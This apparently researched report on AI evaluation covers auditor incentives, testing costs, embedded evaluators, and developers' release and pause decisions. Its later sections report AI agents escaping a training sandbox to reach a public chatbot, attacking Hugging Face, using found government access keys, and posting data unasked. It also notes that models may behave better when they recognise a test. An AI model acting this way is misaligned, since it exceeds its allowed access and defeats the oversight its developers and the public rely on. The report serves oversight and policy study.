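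Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the old price, auditors often could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The engineers also checked some plants under the old system and found that many of the audit reports were false. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

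Under the new system, that figure fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28 percent cut. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

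The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

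Nobody knows how much each of the four changes would have achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues expect that a higher fee without checks would have done little, because auditors could have kept the extra money and continued inventing results.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor any choice. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* records that the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee.

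### What Gujarat can teach AI regulators

An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or access has much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. The trial shows that changing who chooses and pays an evaluator, and checking its work, can change what the same evaluator reports. Honest reports can also change a company's behaviour if a regulator acts on them, because without the threat of penalties a factory would have had little reason to clean up.

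Checking an AI evaluation is harder than checking a pollution audit. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team can also repeat a test of an AI system, which would expose invented results, but no instrument measures the chance that the system will cause a catastrophe. If the test misses the danger, both teams will get the same wrong result.

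Factories under both audit systems knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day. AI systems that recognise tests could similarly behave better during them. Unannounced visits helped in Gujarat, and the closest equivalent for AI would be to check how a system behaves in ordinary use.

AI testing also differs from auditing in Gujarat in its stakes and the size of its market. In Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the least accurate. A developer with billions of dollars at stake could offer far more for a lenient report, so AI evaluators would need a much larger bonus for accuracy or a much more severe penalty for dishonesty. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year.

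Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year if they need time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to AI evaluators, who have to understand a developer's systems before they can test them well. But a longer assignment also gives the developer more time to win the evaluator over.

### Cash payments in the United States and Kenya

OpenResearch, a nonprofit research lab, ran the largest recent American trial of unconditional cash. Two charities gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in Texas or Illinois. Their average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by 40 percent.

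In the January 2026 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. The share of recipients who were working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower.

Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For every extra dollar of cash, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. The larger payment was $11,400 a year more than the smaller one, so a typical household received about $3,200 less from other sources and was about $8,200 better off overall.

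People spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs. They showed more interest in starting a business but were not clearly more likely to start one. Their reported well-being rose in the first year, then returned to the level of the comparison group. OpenResearch also reports that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely.

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, began a longer trial in rural Kenya in 2018. About 200 villages received money in one of three forms: $22.50 a month for 12 years, the same monthly amount for two years, or a single payment of about $500. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after two years, when all three groups had received roughly the same total.

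In villages with a basic income, people started more businesses and earned more from them. The total amount of work did not change, but people moved from working for wages to working for themselves. Banerjee says in Community Jameel's *Giving the poor a wodge of cash* that, contrary to what critics expect, the cash did not make people lazy or lead them to spend it badly.

The form of payment made a large difference. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reports that people who received a single payment started more businesses and earned more from them than people due to receive monthly payments for 12 years. The monthly payments add up to $3,240, more than six times the single payment, but it is hard to open a shop or buy a motorcycle with $22.50 a month.

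The 12-year group in turn did better than the two-year group, according to Central Florida Public Media's version of the same report, although both had received $540 by then. The promise of later payments must therefore have changed how people used the earlier ones. If the gains from AI are shared through payments, those that people trust to continue may help them more than the same payments from a scheme that the next government could cancel.

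The effects on work differed between the two trials, probably because their recipients had different opportunities. In a poor village, a little capital can let someone start a business they couldn't afford to start before. The American recipients mostly used the money for everyday expenses and time off.

### From paying some people to paying everyone

These trials provide much less evidence about life after mass automation, when a government might have to support most of its citizens. The American recipients lived in an economy where employers still wanted workers, and 58 percent of the participants had jobs at the start, according to the Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, an American government database of such studies. The trial therefore measured how much less people choose to work when they have other income, not what happens to people whom nobody will hire.

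A payment of $12,000 a year adds 40 percent to the income of a household that earned $29,900 if its members keep their jobs, but leaves the household with 60 percent less than before if it loses all its earnings to AI. The trial found that recipients could afford more leisure, but this is no evidence either way on whether a household without earnings could pay its rent.

The fall in work would also matter less if machines could do the same work more cheaply. Today, when a recipient works fewer hours, the economy loses what that person would have produced, and the government loses some tax. With such machines, neither loss would be large. One of the main objections to a basic income would then be much weaker, and the question of what gives people's days a purpose would matter more. The American trial provides only slight evidence on this question. Money alone did not raise well-being for long,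 even among people who could still work.

Paying everyone could also change prices and wages. A thousand recipients spread across parts of two states cannot push up rents, but giving everyone in the country an extra $1,000 a month might, especially in cities where builders cannot add homes quickly. The Kenyan trial comes closer to a universal payment because it covered whole villages. But according to a comment on *Early findings from the world’s largest UBI study*, its estimates for nearby markets were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise or fall in prices. After automation, prices might fall if machines made goods cheaply. Neither trial can show which effect would be larger.

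Donors outside the recipients' communities provided most of the money in both trials, so the recipients gained without their neighbours paying higher taxes. Giving $1,000 a month to 100 million adults would cost $1.2 trillion a year, and the taxes needed to raise that sum would affect work and investment in ways that no trial with outside funding can measure.

The American payments also stopped after three years, which gave people a reason to keep their jobs. Permanent payments might lead more of them to leave work, or might encourage them to train for a different career, just as the promise of longer payments encouraged investment in Kenya. A closer test of life after automation would be to make payments for many years to everyone in a town whose main employer had just closed. But people there could still move away to find work, which would not help them if AI had replaced workers everywhere.

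## What testing costs and who pays for it

Under Gujarat's old system, factories paid too little for a proper audit. Careful AI tests also cost more than many independent testers can afford. The cost has risen as testers have moved from asking models questions to giving them long tasks.

### The price of a test run

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems.

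| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Cost of testing one system |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Answer questions of 42 kinds | $85 to $10,926 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle requests from airline customers | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need research and tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
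| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

All of these except the first evaluate agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. The figures date from April 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have since come out.

Agents are expensive to test because they usually reread their earlier work at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 50 steps, the agent has read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 1.275 million tokens. At Claude Opus 4.1's price of $15 per million tokens, that costs about $19. A task with 100 steps costs about $76, four times as much for twice the steps. Storing text that the model has already read lowers the cost, as does switching to a cheaper model. At Gemini 2.0 Flash's price of 10 cents per million, the 100-step task costs 51 cents.

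Models that reason at length before answering generate more text, and Opus 4.1's price for generating text is five times its price for reading it. But higher spending does not reliably improve the score. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 percent. The two agents used different models and different software to connect the model to its tools. A safety tester therefore can't easily tell when to stop spending, because a dangerous ability might appear only with longer reasoning or better software.

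### Why one run is not enough

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once. That paid for 21,730 attempts, at about $1.84 each. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

Agents need repeated test runs because their results vary. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent if it has to succeed at each task eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60 percent chance of success on every run of every task, independent of the other runs, it would score only 0.6⁸, or 1.7 percent. It must therefore complete some tasks almost every time and others rarely, and a single run cannot show which.

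Safety testers often look for much rarer behaviour. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 attempts. Those would cost about $5,500 at the leaderboard's average price, or $1.4 million at PaperBench's price of $466 per paper, which includes $66 for grading. Finding behaviour that happens once in 100,000 attempts would cost about a hundred times as much.

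Most of these sums are small for a leading developer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million. Running the leaderboard's tests eight times costs about $36,000 per model, less than 0.1% of that. Delay can cost a developer far more. The company in the opening example earns about $27 million a day in profit during its year's lead, so one extra day of testing would cost it more than 700 times the computing bill. A university loses no sales while waiting for results, but a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

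### Shorter tests

Testers can sometimes get nearly the same results for much less money. The original HELM comparison of 30 models cost roughly $100,000. Researchers later found that 0.5 to 1 percent of the computing gave almost the same ranking, which would have cost $500 to $1,000. Another group cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2 percent. This works because the differences between models often show up in a small share of the questions.

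The savings are much smaller for agents. One method keeps only the tasks that agents have solved 30 to 70 percent of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The leaderboard's $40,000 would fall to roughly $11,000 to $20,000. Each remaining task is a long run with an unpredictable result. Researchers have found no general way to shorten tests that involve training a new model.

A shorter test that preserves the ranking may be worse at detecting danger. The method for agents drops the tasks that almost no agent can do, which is where a new ability would show up first.

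Testers could also save money by sharing results. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist might each pay $9,500 to run PaperBench on the same model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using expensive results even twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. But some repetition is worth paying for, as the repeat measurements in Gujarat showed.

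### Expensive to find and soon cheap to use

Testing the newest abilities is getting more expensive, while using any given ability is getting cheaper. Cottier describes both trends in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk from the first year of reasoning models, which perform better on many tasks the longer they think. Cottier expected thorough and timely testing of such models to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 each year.

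Suppose a new model can plan a cyberattack, but only with $1,000 worth of reasoning. A year later, the same plan would cost between $1.11 and $111, depending on how fast prices fall. The cost would fall to a tenth in about four months at the fastest rate and about 13 months at the slowest.

A tester could save money by waiting. If a full set of tests costs $1 million today, the same tests might cost between $1,100 and $111,000 in a year. Cottier's range is very wide, and he says prices may not keep falling at the same speed. By then, however, criminals could also afford to carry out the attack being tested. Testing early is worth the higher price only if somebody uses the extra months, for example to repair the software that the attack would target.

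### Who tests and who funds them

Developers test their own models and invite outsiders to test them. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long periods of independent work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company listed five outside testers of its o3 model: the American and British government institutes and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

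Government institutes do not need fees from developers, but they need access to unreleased models. Their money for computing is also limited, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists them among the testers whose budgets limit them before their technical ability does.

Donors support many of the independent groups, which creates a different conflict of interest. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for more testing. Those policy groups are in effect campaigning for their sister organisations' income. Leicht expects opponents of regulation to use this against evaluators, even if the tests are sound.

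Leicht would prefer commercial evaluators with no political mission, working for governments and civil society groups that decide which tests to order. But commercial testing has caused political trouble too, as when Dan Hendrycks helped to draft SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI tests. Leicht thinks this reduced support for the bill, although Hendrycks later resolved the conflict of interest. A company that sold tests to developers and also published rankings of those developers would have the same reason to be lenient as a rating agency paid by the companies whose bonds it rates.

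Some evaluators refuse developers' money. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its 2026 study of Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. If a year of an expert's time costs $400,000, METR's donors paid about $210,000 for the staff time. Staff time can therefore cost much more than running benchmarks.

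An evaluator that refuses fees has one less reason to be lenient, but the developer still decides whether to give it access again. Donors also have less money than developers. If testing has to grow as fast as AI does, free work by a few nonprofits may not be enough.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as groups that would work inside the company.

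The terms vary between arrangements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the OpenAI arrangements. The table compares them with METR's study of Anthropic, which began in August.

| | METR's study of Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 months, with six staff |
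| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Whether models try to undermine their training or oversight |
| What the developer can hold back | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |
| What the evaluator can reveal anyway | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its limits affected the conclusions | The conditions and limits of its work |

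OpenAI pays for the computing in Transluce's pilot but pays Transluce nothing. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will also receive the unredacted report.

Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but the ban on publishing results about such models leaves a large gap in what the public can learn. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release.

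Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

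In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI says the programme meets the company's commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. Both claims could be true if Altman promised more than the accord requires.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's study shows what access to confidential figures can add. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. The confidential version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than 2 times plausible. METR calculated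 from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

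METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

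METR got much of this information from interviews with about 15 employees and from data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, which no benchmark could replace. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis bears on whether AI R&D will keep accelerating.

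A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Anthropic can't hide evidence unnoticed, because METR has the right to reveal that redactions occurred. In models of disclosure, buyers who notice a seller's silence assume the worst. They can't draw that conclusion from a redaction here, because the evidence might be alarming, useful to rivals, or both. If a government institute or another official reader could see the full report without publishing it, it could tell Parliament whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

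METR depends on Anthropic for access but has not been especially lenient. METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its warning threshold by then.

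It is hard to tell whether the study changed what Anthropic did. The company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold before METR published the study. On 10 November, five days after publication, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations about future models.

### A proposal for regular audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want arrangements like these to become regular audits. Auditors would check a developer's safety claims and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed, for example after a major update to the model.

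The proposal, published in January, describes four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best practice at the time and relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that all developers near the leading edge meet level 1 and that the most advanced reach level 2 soon. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's study of Anthropic had some features of level 2, but it covered one question rather than the whole company.

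Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Gujarat's central fund is one such method.

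Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if governments or insurers demanded audits. Leicht warns about this kind of overlap. It strengthens the case for someone outside the field to decide how much auditing to require, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Leicht also criticises what evaluators choose to test and how people interpret the results. Frightening results attract press attention and can help developers, because a model that could assist a hacker must be capable. Evaluators therefore have a reason to test for the most extreme things a model can do and neglect how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. People also read the same result in opposite ways. If a model schemes after a tester prompts it to, worried readers see a dangerous ability, while sceptics see a model following instructions.

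Leicht thinks that if developers keep releasing models after alarming test results and nothing bad happens, people will learn to ignore the tests. Leicht would like each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, such as releasing the model, limiting it or holding it back. That proposal dates from when OpenAI's o1 model was new. METR's 2026 reviews come closer to such a recommendation by stating whether the risk is low and whether a company has crossed its own threshold, but they still leave the decision to the company.

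### Effects on society

Every benchmark in the table of costs measures whether a system can finish a task, not how its use affects people, such as whether an AI tutor helps pupils learn or police software sends officers to the wrong places. OpenAI's four pilots concern the behaviour of models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. But the audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues include some social harms, such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

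Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that benchmarks and short trials reveal little about a system's effects in practice. They describe a prominent law school that nearly signed a contract forbidding any "test or review" of a new AI product, but had the clause removed at the last minute. American federal agencies have more protection because government rules require them to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it afterwards and keep the right to do both in their contracts.

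Studies of social effects are slow and need many people. To reliably detect a change of a tenth of a standard deviation, a randomised trial needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups. At $100 per person, the trial would cost $320,000, the same as running the whole agent leaderboard eight times. Time is a larger obstacle than money. A tester can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but a trial in schools can still take a full school year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The developer also has little reason to pay for the trial, since most of the benefit goes to schools, patients or voters.

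### Whether the tests prevented harm

None of these costs shows whether testing is worth the money. In the opening example, a disaster would cost $2 trillion, so a $320,000 set of tests would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of disaster by one in six million, a change too small for anyone to measure. But the tests would be worth nothing if the developer would have made the same decision without them.

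The best available evidence that testing is useful is that it has changed decisions. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards because of doubts about biological weapons. But nobody knows whether anyone would have used the models to build a weapon without those safeguards.

Testers may also be examining models too late in development. In 2026, autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research was preparing to work inside AI developers when it wrote this, so it stood to benefit from that conclusion. But if it is right, developers could spend far more on testing models just before release and still miss similar failures.

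## Release decisions, pauses and agreements on record

Testing protects people only if somebody acts on the results. Developers have reacted to worrying results by releasing models slowly, keeping discoveries secret or pausing work, and some now want laws that would slow all developers down. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies that made them.

### Staged and restricted releases

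In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short prompt into a fairly convincing news story. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation, spam and abuse, so it first published a version with 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the full model. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

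Outside researchers had to wait nine months for the full model, although OpenAI gave some partners early access. The delay also protected the public for less time than OpenAI had planned, because in August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the danger may have been small from the start. The second seems more likely, because nobody has documented a wave of misuse after the graduates' copy or the full release.

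Anthropic had firmer evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was skilled at finding software flaws, which criminals could have used to attack widely used programs. Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave access to selected technology companies, security firms and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws first. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised participants up to $100 million of free use.

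Anthropic gave up sales, and companies outside the programme had to rely on the participants to find flaws in shared software. Repairs have been slow. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. The list may lag behind repairs, but a head start is much less useful if maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as the model finds them.

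### Withholding a discovery about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help to keep the internet secure. The companies wrote in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

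The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) describes how the public learned about the danger from future quantum computers before it learned how urgent that danger was. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called for national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to resist these computers. On the same day, eight technology companies urged organisations everywhere to make the same move.

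Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the matter was "a big deal" but that he could not give details yet. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk. Those methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

Anthropic and OpenAI took three more days to say that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure messy and confusing. Without details, people speculated online that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks.

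Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing separate research on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, just as organisations were hearing that they should adopt such algorithms. According to Johnson, the research suggests the algorithms' foundations may be weaker than expected, but not by enough to stop using them.

Secrecy will probably delay hostile groups for only a limited time, because two companies have already found weaknesses independently. If a hostile group had a 5 percent chance each month of making the same discovery, its chance of succeeding would be 26 percent within six months and 84 percent within three years. Withholding the methods therefore helps most if people replace the affected cryptography quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027.

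Much of the cost falls on other organisations, which have to replace their encryption sooner without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. Independent cryptographers also can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat.

Anthropic and OpenAI also used the statement to defend their research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument if adversaries have models of similar ability. But if American companies are well ahead, their pace partly determines when anyone can make such discoveries, especially if somebody steals a model.

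### Safety policies that developers write for themselves

Many developers have a written policy on when a model is too dangerous to release. Under the approach set out in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, a company chooses risk thresholds, commits to specific protections at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if the protections are not ready. It makes these choices before it has a finished product ready to sell, when caution costs it less revenue.

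OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal safety group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

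A company can also rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

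This argument depends partly on how much danger the careful developer creates. If three developers each create a third of the danger and one stops while the other two carry on as before, the danger falls by a third. If the careful developer creates only a tenth, its pause removes only a tenth, and the world also loses some of that developer's safety research. Anthropic's case is therefore stronger if the company is safer than its rivals, which outsiders can't easily verify.

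In November, critics replied with a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

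The critics have a point about the timing of the change, because a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close and stopping is expensive, and Anthropic cited those conditions as its reason for withdrawing the promise. But a promise that a company will not keep under pressure also falsely reassures the public, and Anthropic at least announced the change before anyone had to rely on the old commitment.

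### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused twice in 2026. It gave two reasons for concern in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August: its own AI systems had attacked Hugging Face, and there was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking ability.

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused only some of its training. Axios described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well at tasks.

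The pause delayed Astra only briefly. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, wrote on 11 September that OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra. Demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing capacity. The commercial launch came less than four weeks after a warning about the highest threshold. It did not necessarily break the company's policy, which allows a release once safeguards are strong enough.

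The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent on a search task with a stored copy of the web, so that the agent would not need the internet. The agent found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI first stopped that training run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it had checked that the gap was closed and done more security testing.

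By then OpenAI was also reviewing several incidents from the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's agents had found keys for accessing data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

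*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started attacking other organisations' systems. If the report is right, some people at OpenAI knew enough to act earlier, and the pauses came only after the harm had started.

OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. It says the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it has not published an estimate of the harm. The immediate commercial cost seems to have been small. On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant. That day, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

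Falling behind could cost a lab much more than the lost sales. In Gan's model, a lab that arrives a month later than its rivals loses 2.75 percent of its expected value. At that rate, an 11-day delay would cost a company worth $1.4 trillion about 1 percent, or about $14 billion. This estimate is rough because the model relies on assumed numbers and OpenAI may have made up some of the lost time.

At a staff meeting earlier in September, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. No rival is publicly known to have stopped alongside OpenAI. President Trump ruled out slowing the industry, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

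### The rules that followed

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this a long-term aim because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

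OpenAI already had a safety case for its training run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The September incident showed that the first assumption was false. Because OpenAI had written it down, the company could tell that its argument for continuing had failed. This is one of the benefits that Barnett and Thiergart expect from making developers state their assumptions.

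OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use. OpenAI must now review a model before moving it to the next stage. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

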